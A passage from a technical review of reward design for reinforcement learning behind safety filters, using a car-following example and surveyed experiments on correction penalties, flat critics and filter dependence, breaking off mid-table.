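A filter that looks for the nearest acceptable action, as barrier and predictive filters do, has already calculated everything needed for a graded penalty.

Eisele and colleagues subtract the plain distance between the two actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had the best results with the squared distance, which Markgraf and colleagues describe as a common choice. In the example, the penalty for accelerating at 2 m/s² is 13 times the penalty for braking at 1 m/s² under the plain distance, and 169 times under the squared distance. Squaring therefore concentrates the penalty on large errors and leaves very little for proposals that narrowly miss the limit.

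When the action includes both steering and acceleration, the units matter. Suppose the filter corrects the steering angle by 0.1 radians, which is nearly 6 degrees, and the acceleration by 1 m/s². The squared corrections are 0.01 and 1, so the penalty is almost entirely about acceleration. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron divide each correction by half the range of that control before squaring:

$$P = \sum_i \left( \frac{u_{\text{proposed},i} - u_{\text{executed},i}}{\Delta_i} \right)^2$$

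Here $\Delta_i$ is half the range of control $i$. If steering can vary by 0.5 radians either way and acceleration by 5 m/s² either way, corrections of 0.1 radians and 1 m/s² are each a fifth of $\Delta_i$, and each contributes 0.04. Equal weights are still a choice, since at high speed a small change in steering can matter more than a large change in acceleration.

Correction size also depends on how the filter picks the replacement. Suppose the filter in the example had the same limit of −1.25 m/s² but responded to every rejected proposal by braking fully, at 5 m/s². Braking at 1 m/s² would then give a correction of 4 m/s², and accelerating at 2 m/s² a correction of 7 m/s². The first proposal's penalty would be more than half the second's, although the first proposal is only 0.25 m/s² from being acceptable.

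The penalty would also jump at the limit. A proposal to brake at 1.26 m/s² would receive no penalty, while one to brake at 1.24 m/s² would produce a correction of 3.76 m/s². Much of this penalty works like a binary unsafe flag. If the filter substitutes a random safe action instead of a fixed backup, two identical proposals in the same state can receive different penalties. Measuring the distance to the nearest acceptable action would solve both problems, but a filter with a fixed backup may be unable to find that action.

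### Barrier residual

The barrier residual measures a proposal by its effect on safety. In the example, the filter allows the spare distance $h$ to shrink by at most 15 metres per second. If the leader brakes fully while the car accelerates at 2 m/s², $h$ shrinks by 28 metres per second. The residual is the difference, −13. For any acceleration $u$ in this state, it is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \gamma h = (-20 - 4u) + 15 = -5 - 4u$$

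A negative residual means the proposal breaks the barrier condition. In this example, its size is 4 times the size of the correction, so corrections of 0.25 and 3.25 give residuals of size 1 and 13. The factor of 4 is the car's speed divided by its maximum braking deceleration, 20 ÷ 5. With one control and one constraint, the size of a rejected proposal's residual is always the size of the correction multiplied by a factor that depends on the state.

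Within a single state, then, the residual and the correction size rank proposals in the same order, but they differ between states. A proposal 1 m/s² above the limit has a correction size of 1 at any speed, but its residual is −2 at 10 m/s and −6 at 30 m/s. The residual therefore weights the same error more heavily at high speed, which makes sense because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At a standstill the factor is zero, so the residual is the same for every acceleration.

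The relationship still holds for several controls if there is only one constraint. *CBF-RL* gives the formula for the nearest safe action in that case, which implies that the correction size is the size of the residual divided by the length of a vector that describes how strongly each control affects $h$. With several constraints, no single factor converts a residual into a correction size, because an action may break two constraints at once, and the nearest action that satisfies both can be further away than either residual indicates.

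Each constraint also has its own residual, and the designer has to combine them. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) turns each residual into a penalty proportional to the violation, up to a maximum of 1. It averages the penalties for all the other vehicles, then averages the result with the penalties for the left and right road edges. If there are five other vehicles and the car is on course to hit one of them, even the maximum penalty for that vehicle adds only 1/15 to the combined penalty. Using the largest penalty instead would keep it at its full value, but it would hide any other violations.

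The residual also measures the margin by which an accepted proposal meets the condition. Braking at 2 m/s², for example, gives +3. If the designer added the residual directly to the reward, full braking would add +15, and the policy could gain reward by braking unnecessarily. *CBF-RL* and Xu and Alrifaee both avoid this by setting positive residuals to zero.

A system can calculate the residual without overriding any action. Xu and Alrifaee use it purely as a training reward, partly because the filter's optimisation problem becomes difficult to solve when many vehicles interact. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron offer an optional addition to their method that adds the squared violation directly to the quantity the policy update minimises, so this signal does not have to pass through the reward and the critic. In the car-following example, the squared violation would be 0, 1 and 169 for the three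 proposals.

### Distance and time to collision

Distance and time to collision are the easiest safety measures to calculate, and they do not require a filter. Xu and Alrifaee compare their residual-based reward with penalties based on each. For time to collision $T$ and a threshold $T_{\text{max}}$, the penalty is

$$P = \min\left\{\max\left\{\frac{T_{\text{max}} - T}{T_{\text{max}}},\, 0\right\},\, 1\right\}$$

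The time-to-collision penalty is zero when the time to collision is at or above a threshold, and it rises to 1 as that time falls to zero. With a threshold of 6 seconds, a time to collision of 4.5 seconds gives a penalty of 0.25. The distance penalty has the same form, with metres in place of seconds.

These graded penalties depend on the car's current situation. All three proposals in the example receive 0.25, because the gap and the speeds are the same whatever the policy proposes. The action's effect appears only in the next state. If the leader holds its speed, the time to collision a tenth of a second later is 4.59 seconds after the proposal to brake at 2 m/s² and 4.51 seconds after either of the others. While the filter is on, a penalty based only on the car's actual state therefore cannot show which rejected proposal was worse.

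Penalties based on measures such as distance to other vehicles still give the learner feedback when the filter accepts every action. If a policy always follows the car ahead as closely as the filter permits, the correction size is zero, but a penalty for short distances would still encourage the policy to leave more room. The same penalty may also discourage acceptable driving, since a car merging into dense traffic has to come close to other vehicles.

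Xu and Alrifaee tested the three rewards without a filter at a simulated four-way intersection. They scored the policies over 60 seconds, adding a point for each vehicle that reached its exit, subtracting one for each collision and deducting points for uncomfortable driving. Averaged over all settings, the residual reward scored 7.2, time to collision −2.3 and distance −2.8. With the best setting for each, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5.

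Much of the residual's average advantage over time to collision therefore comes from being easier to tune, since it has one threshold to set and the other two rewards have two each. The averages also depend on the range of thresholds tested, and a range with fewer poor values would have narrowed the difference. Xu and Alrifaee compared graded signals only with one another, not with a binary flag.

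### Rewards that combine several signals

*CBF-RL* applies two graded penalties to the same proposal. Written with the terms used here, its safety reward is

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(\text{residual},\, 0) + \left[\exp\left(-\frac{(\text{correction size})^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1\right]$$

The barrier term is zero for an acceptable proposal and falls in proportion to the violation. The correction term also starts at zero but cannot fall below −1. The constant $\sigma$ determines how quickly it approaches that limit. In the car-following example, with $\sigma = 0.5$, braking at 1 m/s² gives −1 from the barrier term and −0.22 from the correction term, a total of −1.22. Accelerating at 2 m/s² gives −13 and almost exactly −1, a total of about −14.

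For large errors, the correction term therefore becomes a constant penalty, and only the barrier term still varies with the size of the error. The total reward still has no lower bound, because the barrier term can fall indefinitely.

In *CBF-RL*'s simulated navigation task, the two terms measure the same thing. The robot controls its velocity directly, and $h$ is its distance from the nearest obstacle or wall, so the factor linking the residual to the correction is 1. *CBF-RL* multiplies the safety reward by 100. A correction of 0.1 then lowers the reward by 13.9 points, while moving towards the goal earns at most 20 points per step. The robot also trains with the filter on.

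*RefineDrive* combines a flag with a graded score for the driving model's four-second trajectories. No filter overrides these trajectories. A simulator runs each one, and the flag $F$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, stays on the drivable area and keeps a safe time to collision. Otherwise $F$ is 0. The graded safety score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k\left[(1-\rho_k)\,\bar m_k + \rho_k\,\bar t_k\right]$$

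The sum covers obstacle clearance, time to collision and position on the road. For each of these, $\bar m_k$ is the smallest margin during the trajectory and $\bar t_k$ is the time of the first violation, both scaled between 0 and 1. With no violation, $\bar t_k$ is 1. The weights $w_k$ add to 1, and $\rho_k$ sets the balance between margin and timing. A trajectory that leaves the road after one second has a $\bar t_k$ of 0.25 for road position, and one that leaves after three seconds has 0.75.

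The full reward also includes $P$, which here stands for the car's progress along its route:

$$R = 2F + (1 - 0.5F)\,S + 0.25\,F P$$

An unsafe trajectory receives only $S$, which lies between 0 and 1, while a safe one receives between 2 and 2.75, so no amount of progress can make an unsafe trajectory score higher than a safe one. Among safe trajectories, going from no progress to full progress adds 0.25, the same as raising the safety score by 0.5. For example, a safe trajectory with a safety score of 0.5 and full progress receives 2.5, while one with a safety score of 0.9 and progress of 0.4 receives 2.55.

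The graded score is particularly useful because *RefineDrive*'s learning algorithm samples several trajectories for the same scene and compares their rewards. If the trajectories are all safe or all unsafe, they all get the same flag, but $S$ can still distinguish them.

This calculation uses the simulated outcome of the whole trajectory, including when the first violation occurs. A filter in a moving car would have to predict that outcome.

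## Why a binary flag can leave the policy without a direction

A learning algorithm improves a policy in small steps, so it needs feedback that indicates which small change to a proposal would raise the return. In the running example, the filter requires the car to brake at 1.25 m/s² or harder. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², then 1.9 m/s² would be slightly less dangerous. But the filter would make the car brake identically in both cases, so the improvement appears in the training data only if the feedback differs between the two proposals.

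### Many proposals with the same outcome

Markgraf and colleagues call this problem action aliasing. A filter that substitutes the nearest safe action maps many different unsafe proposals to the same executed action. In the example, it turns every acceleration above −1.25 m/s² into −1.25 m/s². A critic that judges proposals estimates the value of proposing $u$ in state $s$ as

$$Q(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

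where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The reward and the next state depend only on the executed action, so every proposal above the limit has the same value as a proposal to brake at exactly 1.25 m/s². Plotted against acceleration, the critic's prediction is a plateau that starts at the limit and continues up to the car's maximum acceleration. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. An algorithm that follows the critic's slope has no reason to change a proposal on the plateau.

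With two controls, the critic can still have a slope in one direction. Suppose the boundary of the safe actions is a straight line in the plane of steering and acceleration. The proposals that the filter maps to the same executed action then lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary. Moving a proposal parallel to the boundary changes the executed action, so the critic has a slope in that direction. At a corner where two constraints meet, the filter maps a wedge of proposals to one action, so the critic has no slope in any direction inside the wedge.

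While the filter is on, a flat critic doesn't make the car unsafe, but it can reduce the return when the best action lies further inside the safe range than the limit. Suppose that braking at 2 m/s² now would avoid much harsher braking later. A policy that proposes braking at 1.3 m/s² can learn this from the critic's slope. If the policy instead proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the critic is flat there and gives no direction for improvement, so the car keeps braking at the limit of 1.25 m/s².

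Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions and used the critic's slope to update a single action 50 times. Without a filter, the action reached the optimum, which was safe. With the filter, the action settled outside the safe set, and the filter's corrected version of it also missed the optimum.

The plateau is also too high for driving without a filter, because the critic gives "accelerate at 2 m/s²" the value of gentle braking. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, attribute a severe case of filter dependence to this overvaluation. They used soft actor-critic to train a policy for three simulated robots crossing an area with four obstacles, with the filter on and no penalty in the reward for its corrections. When they removed the filter, 98.3%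 of episodes had collisions.

### Lowering the plateau and tilting it

A constant penalty subtracts the same amount from the value of every rejected proposal. This creates a sudden drop in value at the limit, but the value is still the same for all proposals beyond it. A policy that proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² now receives a lower value than one that brakes properly, but the feedback still doesn't indicate which way to change the proposal.

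A penalty on correction size gives the plateau a slope. Subtracting the squared correction with a weight of 1 lowers the value of an unsafe proposal by $(u + 1.25)^2$, which has a slope of $2(u + 1.25)$. At a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s², the slope is 6.5, so reducing the proposal by 0.1 m/s² raises the value by about 0.64. The slope shrinks as the proposal approaches the limit, to 0.5 at −1 m/s². A penalty on the unsquared correction has a slope of 1 everywhere on the plateau.

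The tilt comes entirely from the penalty for the current step. After the override, the car is in the same state whatever the policy proposed, so later penalties are the same for all the aliased proposals. Accepted proposals lead to different states, so their later penalties differ. These penalties can make braking at 2 m/s² preferable to braking at 1.3 m/s² if the harder braking leads to fewer corrections over the next few seconds.

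The argument so far depends on the policy always making the same proposal in the same state and on the critic fitting the plateau exactly. A flag can be more useful if either assumption doesn't hold.

### How exploration noise makes a flag informative

Learning by trial and error requires variation, so most algorithms add random noise to the policy's actions during training. Suppose the policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Some draws may now pass the filter while others fail, and the expected penalty changes smoothly with the mean. Let $d = m + 1.25$ be the distance from the limit to the mean. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\phi$ for its density, the two expected penalties have these slopes:

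$$\frac{d}{dm}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{flag}] = \phi(d), \qquad \frac{d}{dm}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{correction}^2] = 2\left[d\,\Phi(d) + \phi(d)\right]$$

| Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Proposals rejected | Slope of expected flag | Slope of expected squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 99.94% | 0.0020 | 6.50 |
| +1 | 98.8% | 0.032 | 4.51 |
| 0 | 89.4% | 0.183 | 2.60 |
| −1 | 59.9% | 0.387 | 1.07 |
| −2 | 22.7% | 0.301 | 0.26 |

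The flag works well when the policy's mean is near the limit. At a mean of −1 m/s², shifting the mean by 0.1 m/s² changes the share of rejected proposals by almost four percentage points, which an algorithm can detect from a modest amount of data. At a mean of +2 m/s², the same shift changes the share by about 0.02 percentage points. Only about one draw in 1,700 passes the filter there, and until one does, every draw receives the same penalty, so an algorithm that compares each draw with the average finds no difference.

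Giving the flag a larger weight doesn't solve this, because the weight multiplies both the slope and the noise in its estimate. A common way to estimate the slope is to subtract the average penalty from each draw's penalty and multiply the result by the draw's distance from the mean. At a mean of +2 m/s², this method needs about 1,700 draws from the same state before the flag's slope is as large as the standard error of the estimate. With the squared correction as the penalty, it needs two or three.

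Wider exploration makes the flag more useful to the learner. With a standard deviation of 3 m/s² instead of 1, about 14% of the draws around a mean of +2 m/s² pass, and the slope of the expected flag rises from 0.0020 to 0.074. But policies often become less random as they train, so the flag is least useful for a policy that has settled on a very unsafe proposal.

The flag works better in the last row of the table. At a mean of −2 m/s², most proposals pass and the remaining violations are small, so the squared penalty is almost zero. The flag has the steeper slope and pushes the policy away from the limit more strongly. The graded penalty's advantage is therefore largest when the policy is far outside the safe range, and it can disappear when the policy is mostly inside.

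### The filter as part of the environment or part of the policy

The analysis so far treats the filter as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The critic evaluates proposed actions and has to learn the filter's effect from data. Markgraf and colleagues compare this with a design that makes the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the filter to calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

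Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. They also show that some algorithms make identical updates at every iteration in either design. A2C is one example, because it uses a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only the value of states. The designs differ for deterministic policies, which learn from the critic's slope with respect to the action.

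When the algorithm differentiates through the filter, it uses the chain rule:

$$\frac{dQ}{du_{\text{proposed}}} = \frac{dQ}{du_{\text{executed}}} \cdot \frac{du_{\text{executed}}}{du_{\text{proposed}}}$$

In the car-following example, the executed acceleration is the smaller of the proposed acceleration and −1.25 m/s². The second factor is therefore 1 for accepted proposals and 0 for rejected ones. The critic's slope may clearly indicate that harder braking would be better, but the algorithm multiplies it by zero when the proposal is rejected. With several controls, the second factor is a matrix that removes the gradient's component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. Researchers call this loss of gradient the zero-gradient problem.

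Differentiating through the filter therefore moves the effect of aliasing from the critic to the filter's derivative. This does more harm because the derivative is exactly zero every time, whereas a learned critic is only approximately flat.

Adding a penalty to the reward can't fix the filter's derivative. An alternative is to add the squared correction directly to the policy loss. This per-step penalty pulls an unsafe proposal towards the limit, but it has no effect on a proposal that already passes, so it can't move the policy into the interior of the safe set. It also ignores corrections that an action may cause later.

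Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic to deal with both shortcomings. This is a second network that predicts the discounted sum of present and future penalties following a proposal. Its training target is

$$w\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, Q_{\text{pen}}(s', u'_{\text{proposed}})$$

where $w$ is the penalty weight and $u'_{\text{proposed}}$ is the policy's proposal in the next state. The policy update combines two slopes. It follows the ordinary critic's slope through the filter and subtracts the penalty critic's slope at the proposed action, which bypasses the filter. Because the prediction includes later corrections, the policy can move past the limit to a safer action.

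### What the penalties changed in experiments

Markgraf and colleagues tested these designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained the policies with A2C and the deterministic algorithm TD3, using four penalty weights and seven training runs for each setting.

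The first table covers the design with the filter in the environment. It gives the average return, where higher (less negative) is better, with the average number of interventions per episode in brackets. The penalty is the squared correction, and each penalty column uses the weight that gave the highest return.

| Task | TD3, no penalty | TD3, penalty | A2C, no penalty | A2C, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
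| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −13.2 (0.03) | −177.1 (170) | −24.6 (0.5) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.1 (200) | −50.3 (64) |
| Obstacles | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −19.5 (57) | −22.0 (66) |
| Building | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −14.1 (17) | −13.4 (2) |

The penalty raised the return in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in three, even with the weight chosen in hindsight. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. A2C on the pendulum gained by far the most; without a penalty, its policy failed at the task and triggered the filter constantly. TD3 learned the same task without a penalty and with almost no interventions.

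The results also depend on whether safe actions are good for the task. On the pendulum and the quadrotor, the safe set surrounds the position the policy is trained to hold, so moving away from the limit usually helps. In the obstacle task, at least one obstacle always lies between the start and the goal. The shortest safe path runs along the limit, so a penalty that discourages the policy from approaching the limit can make the path worse. With A2C, the penalty lowered the return on this task and increased the number of interventions.

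These experiments compare a graded penalty with no penalty, but do not test a constant one. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier study of electricity demand, by two of the same researchers, in which learners with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none. That study is more direct evidence for graded penalties, although its task was very different.

The second table gives the TD3 returns when the algorithm differentiates through the filter, again with the best weight for each penalty. The last column compares the computing time with that of the environment design.

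| Task | No penalty | Per-step penalty | Penalty critic | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 5.5–6.0 times |
| Quadrotor | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 9.0–12.0 times |
| Obstacles | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6–3.7 times |
| Building | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3–12.5 times |

Without a penalty, differentiating did worse than the environment design on every task except the pendulum, and several runs failed to converge. Both penalties raised the return on all four tasks. In statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or outperformed the environment design with its penalty. The penalty critic did best on three tasks, and the per-step penalty did best on the obstacle task, where the best safe action is usually at the limit and moving further inside gains little.

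This performance required 3 to 12 times as much computation, because the software had to differentiate through an optimisation problem during training. A filter with an explicit formula can avoid solving that problem. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, designed one for a four-legged robot by merging all safety conditions into a single constraint. Calculating one override took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 milliseconds for the optimisation problem with separate constraints.

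Cinun and Hu also tested whether the filter's derivative matters. In one version of their training, the algorithm updated the policy as if the filter left every action unchanged, although the filter still corrected the robot's actions. In the least familiar of three simulated test environments, the success rate fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. The car-following example suggests a possible reason. At the limit of −1.25 m/s², the critic may assign a higher value to braking less, because the car would reach its destination sooner. If the algorithm applies that slope to a proposal of +2 m/s², the proposal moves further from the safe range. The exact derivative avoids this error because it gives the policy no direction there.

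Their results for the correction penalty were mixed. With the exact derivative, removing the penalty raised the success rate from 61.4% to 76.2% in the least familiar environment and from 88.6% to 94.4% in the intermediate one, but lowered it from 98.8% to 95.6% in the most familiar. A graded penalty gives the policy a direction towards fewer corrections, but following it doesn't always improve performance.

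### How flat critics are in practice

A critic network rarely learns a perfectly flat region of values. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this makes aliasing less harmful when the filter is part of the environment, and their TD3 runs with that design had no convergence problems even without a penalty. The same imprecision could also help with a binary flag. If the network smooths the sharp drop in value that a constant penalty creates, its gradient points towards the safe side for proposals just outside the limit. Further out, any remaining gradient is approximation error and may point either way.

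The policy can also leave the plateau indirectly. It uses the same network in every state, so learning to brake harder in states where its proposals pass may change its proposals in similar states where they fail. This may partly explain why TD3 solved the pendulum task without a penalty.

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron found that these effects are not always enough. They trained soft actor-critic policies to balance a pole on a cart, with a filter based on a learned model of the cart's motion. Without a correction penalty, 4 of 10 runs never learned the task and ended with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one of the failed runs, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's prediction varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range. In a run that learned the task, it varied by 1.14.

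Adding a penalty on the squared correction, with a weight of 0.3, fixed all four failed runs, which then reached returns between 134 and 137 with no safety violations. The penalty did not affect the healthy runs. It works through the critic, because Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron subtract it from the reward in the critic's training targets. The critic evaluated proposed actions both with and without the penalty, so the recovery doesn't depend on switching to another type of critic.

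This is the clearest measurement of a flat critic stopping a policy from learning, but it doesn't show that the penalty had to be graded. In the stalled run, 45% of the action range lay outside the region that the filter collapsed. A policy that explored widely would have made some proposals there. With a constant penalty, any of those that the filter accepted would have had a higher value than the aliased proposals. By the Gaussian calculation, that might have been enough to restart learning, but Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron did not test it.

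A learner can also get a direction from the executed action, without any penalty. Gadipudi and colleagues use implicit Q-learning, in which the critic evaluates only actions that the robots executed. The algorithm then pulls the policy's proposals towards those actions, and more strongly towards the ones that turned out well. In the car-following example, a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² would move towards braking at 1.25 m/s². The executed action gives both the direction and the distance, so it carries much of the same information as a graded penalty.

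With this method alone, the three robots collided in 8.0% of episodes without the filter, compared with 98.3% for soft actor-critic. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained soft actor-critic with the graded rewards from *CBF-RL*. Collisions fell to 44.0%, but only 11.4% of the robots reached their goals, apparently because every route through the crowded area passed close to an obstacle or another robot.

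When a policy learns from executed actions, its training data contain few near-collisions because the filter keeps the robots out of them. In a test with 16 robots, policies trained only with implicit Q-learning collided in every episode. To add such examples, Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial near-collision states, used the filter to compute the correct action in each, and trained the policy to imitate those actions. Adding this step eliminated collisions in the three-robot test and reduced them to 7.0% of episodes with 16 robots.

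### Learning safety from yes-or-no labels

Binary feedback can support long-term safety if the learner starts with enough knowledge about how safety varies. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) presents LoBiSaRL, an algorithm that receives only a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each action. It doesn't know how its actions will change the state, and those changes are partly random. The aim is to stay safe, with high probability, at every step until the end of the episode.

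The algorithm relies on several assumptions. The central one is that the probability of a "safe" label depends on a weighted sum of known features:

$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid s, a) = \mu\big(\phi(s,a)^{\top} w\big)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features of the state and action, $w$ is a list of unknown weights, and $\mu$ is a smooth increasing function, such as the logistic function. The features must also change gradually, so that similar actions in similar states are similarly safe. Finally, the designer must supply a conservative policy that changes the state only slightly at each step. For a car, Wachi and colleagues suggest driving at a low constant speed. The further an action departs from this policy, the more the state may change, up to a known limit.

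The assumed formula turns flags into a graded measure. Suppose acceleration $u$ is the only feature that matters in the car-following example, and the probability of a "safe" label is $1/(1+e^{2(u+1.25)})$. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², about 99.85% of the labels are "unsafe", so the algorithm can learn almost nothing from them about which direction is safer. But the weighted sum inside the formula, $-2(u+1.25)$, has the same slope at every acceleration. Once the algorithm has estimated the weights from labels near the limit, it can use that slope for proposals far outside the limit.

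LoBiSaRL uses this score to decide which actions to allow. It calculates a lower bound on an action's score and subtracts the most that the score could fall by the end of the episode. This possible fall grows with the time remaining and with every departure from the conservative policy. If the result is above a threshold, the algorithm allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that qualifies, much as a safety filter does. Wachi and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, this satisfies the long-term safety requirement with high probability.

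Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where an agent moved in its intended direction 80% of the time. LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An algorithm that checked only the next step earned 86% but took an average of 3.3 unsafe actions. The safety labels came from a model of the form LoBiSaRL assumes, so the experiment could not test what happens when this central assumption fails.

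A logistic formula suits some sources of feedback better than others. People labelling driving clips might well disagree more often about borderline cases, which would make the probability of a "safe" label change gradually. A typical filter always returns the same flag for the same proposal in the same state, so the probability jumps from 1 to 0 at the limit, and the formula can only approximate that jump. The designer also has to know in advance which features determine safety. Because a barrier or predictive filter already supplies a correction size, recovering a grade from flags is more useful when the only available judgement is a yes or no, as with a human supervisor or a simple rule.

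## How the size of the penalty changes what is learned

A penalty signals which proposals the learning algorithm should avoid, but it is also part of the reward, so it changes what the algorithm maximises. If the penalty is too small, the policy can rely entirely on the filter for safety. The policy may drive badly to avoid corrections if the penalty is too large. There is also a theoretical case for having no penalty.

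### The case for no penalty

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a policy trained behind a filter can do as well as the best safe policy, even if the reward contains no safety term. The theorem applies to tasks with failure states that the system must never enter. The safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. The filter must be "perfect", meaning that it replaces every action that might take the system out of the safe set with one that cannot, and leaves all other actions unchanged.

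With such a filter, the system never leaves the safe set during training, whichever learning algorithm the engineers use. If a policy's return is within some small amount of the best possible in the filtered environment, it is also within that amount of the best return any safe policy can earn, as long as the filter stays on.

The proof compares two equations for the best achievable value of a state. In the first, the policy may propose anything and the filter decides what the system executes. In the second, there is no filter, but the policy may choose only safe actions:

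$$V(s) = \max_{u_{\text{proposed}}} \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,u_{\text{executed}}) + \gamma V(s')\,\right], \qquad V(s) = \max_{u\ \text{safe}} \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,u) + \gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

A perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe one, so both maxima are taken over the same executed actions, and the two equations are the same. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, they have only one solution, so the best values are equal.

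The barrier filter in the car-following example is not perfect in this sense, because it makes the car brake when it could still safely hold its speed for a moment. For this filter, the same proof shows only that the policy can match the best return available from the actions the filter accepts. If holding speed would have been better, neither a penalty nor longer training can recover the lost return while that filter is on.

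The theorem also requires every training episode to start in the safe set, and the filter, the reward and the system's behaviour to stay the same over time. The second condition fails if engineers keep adjusting the filter during training. Finally, the theorem guarantees convergence with a filter only for algorithms that converge without one and still meet their usual conditions, such as trying the relevant actions often enough. The neural networks used for driving usually have no convergence guarantee even without a filter.

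The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes. In the cart-pole runs that stalled because the critic was flat, a good policy existed, but the algorithm did not find it.

The experiments that accompany the theorem show that an unpenalised policy can learn well. A simulated two-wheel-drive robot car had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task, and drive fast around a circle without crossing a surrounding wall in the other. The policies were trained with soft actor-critic, with five runs per method. One of the filters simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the action if the car came almost to a standstill without a violation. With this filter, the car committed no violations in either task, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of soft actor-critic without a filter.

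On the circle task, the filtered policies got clearly higher returns than the unfiltered one. The unfiltered learner could in principle have driven the same way, so its lower return reflects how much it had learned in the available training time. It probably learned more slowly because fast driving near the wall often ended its episodes early, while the filter kept the car on the track collecting useful data.

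The theorem covers only the actions the car takes, not the ones the policy proposes. Because the filter turns unsafe proposals into safe actions, a policy that is optimal with the filter on can be dangerous with it off.

### What the weight does to a policy that explores

Markgraf and colleagues write that adding a penalty changes the optimisation goal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that, with the filter on, training with a correction penalty should still lead to an optimal and safe policy. The two statements are compatible. A policy that proposes the best safe action itself never triggers a correction, so it incurs no penalty and keeps its full return. No other policy can achieve a higher return, because penalties only subtract. The best achievable return is the same at every weight, for both constant and graded penalties, and the penalty only stops unsafe proposals from earning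 the same return as safe ones.

This argument needs a policy that proposes exactly the action it aims for. A policy that explores with random noise will sometimes land on the wrong side of the limit, and then the weight matters. Suppose that in the car-following example each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration earns one point on the current step. The policy draws its acceleration $u$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the filter caps it at −1.25 m/s². With a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared correction, the algorithm looks for the mean that maximises

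$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min(u, -1.25)\right] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(u + 1.25,\, 0)^2\right]$$

| Weight $\alpha$ | Best mean proposal (m/s²) | Proposals rejected | Average executed acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.67 | 88% | −1.28 |
| 1 | −1.20 | 54% | −1.42 |
| 10 | −1.75 | 16% | −1.79 |
| 100 | −2.22 | 3% | −2.23 |

A larger penalty weight makes the policy keep a wider margin from the limit. The policy then relies less on the filter but brakes harder than necessary, which lowers its reward. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the best mean approaches the limit for any positive weight.

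With no penalty, there is no best mean. The filter changes any draw above −1.25 m/s² to exactly −1.25, so only draws below that value lose reward, by braking too hard. The further the mean moves into the unsafe range, the fewer draws brake too hard. Under exploration noise, an unpenalised policy can therefore keep raising its expected reward by proposing more acceleration, which may be one cause of filter dependence.

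A constant penalty also creates a margin. With a penalty of one point per rejected proposal, the best mean is −1.51 m/s², and 30% of proposals are rejected. The two kinds of penalty differ more in how easily the algorithm returns from far outside the limit than in the mean it finally learns.

### A drone trained at four penalty weights

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested correction penalties over a thousandfold range of weights. In simulation, a small Crazyflie quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, and the policy set the thrust of its four rotors 50 times a second. Each step earned up to one point for staying close to the moving target, so a perfect flight would score 250. The allowed region was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so perfect tracking would have broken the position limits.

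The study made three changes to standard PPO training. A predictive filter corrected the policy's actions, a penalty proportional to the squared correction was subtracted from the reward, and every episode started from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. It trained policies with every combination of these changes, with five runs each, and tested them from 100 safe starting states with the filter on.

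Filtering the actions nearly eliminated training violations, especially when combined with the safe starts. The safe starts also sped up learning and raised the final return. Penalising corrections with a weight of 1 reduced violations, raised the return and made the flight smoother. Combining all three gave the highest return but made each training step take five times as long as in ordinary training. However, policies trained with filtering and safe starts passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps.

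A second experiment varied the penalties. The "standard" policies were trained without a filter and received a constant penalty whenever the drone broke a limit. The "filtered" policies were trained with all three changes. The column for command changes measures how much the rotor commands varied during a flight, so lower numbers mean smoother flying.

| Training | Penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter | Changes in commands | Training steps in violation |
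|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
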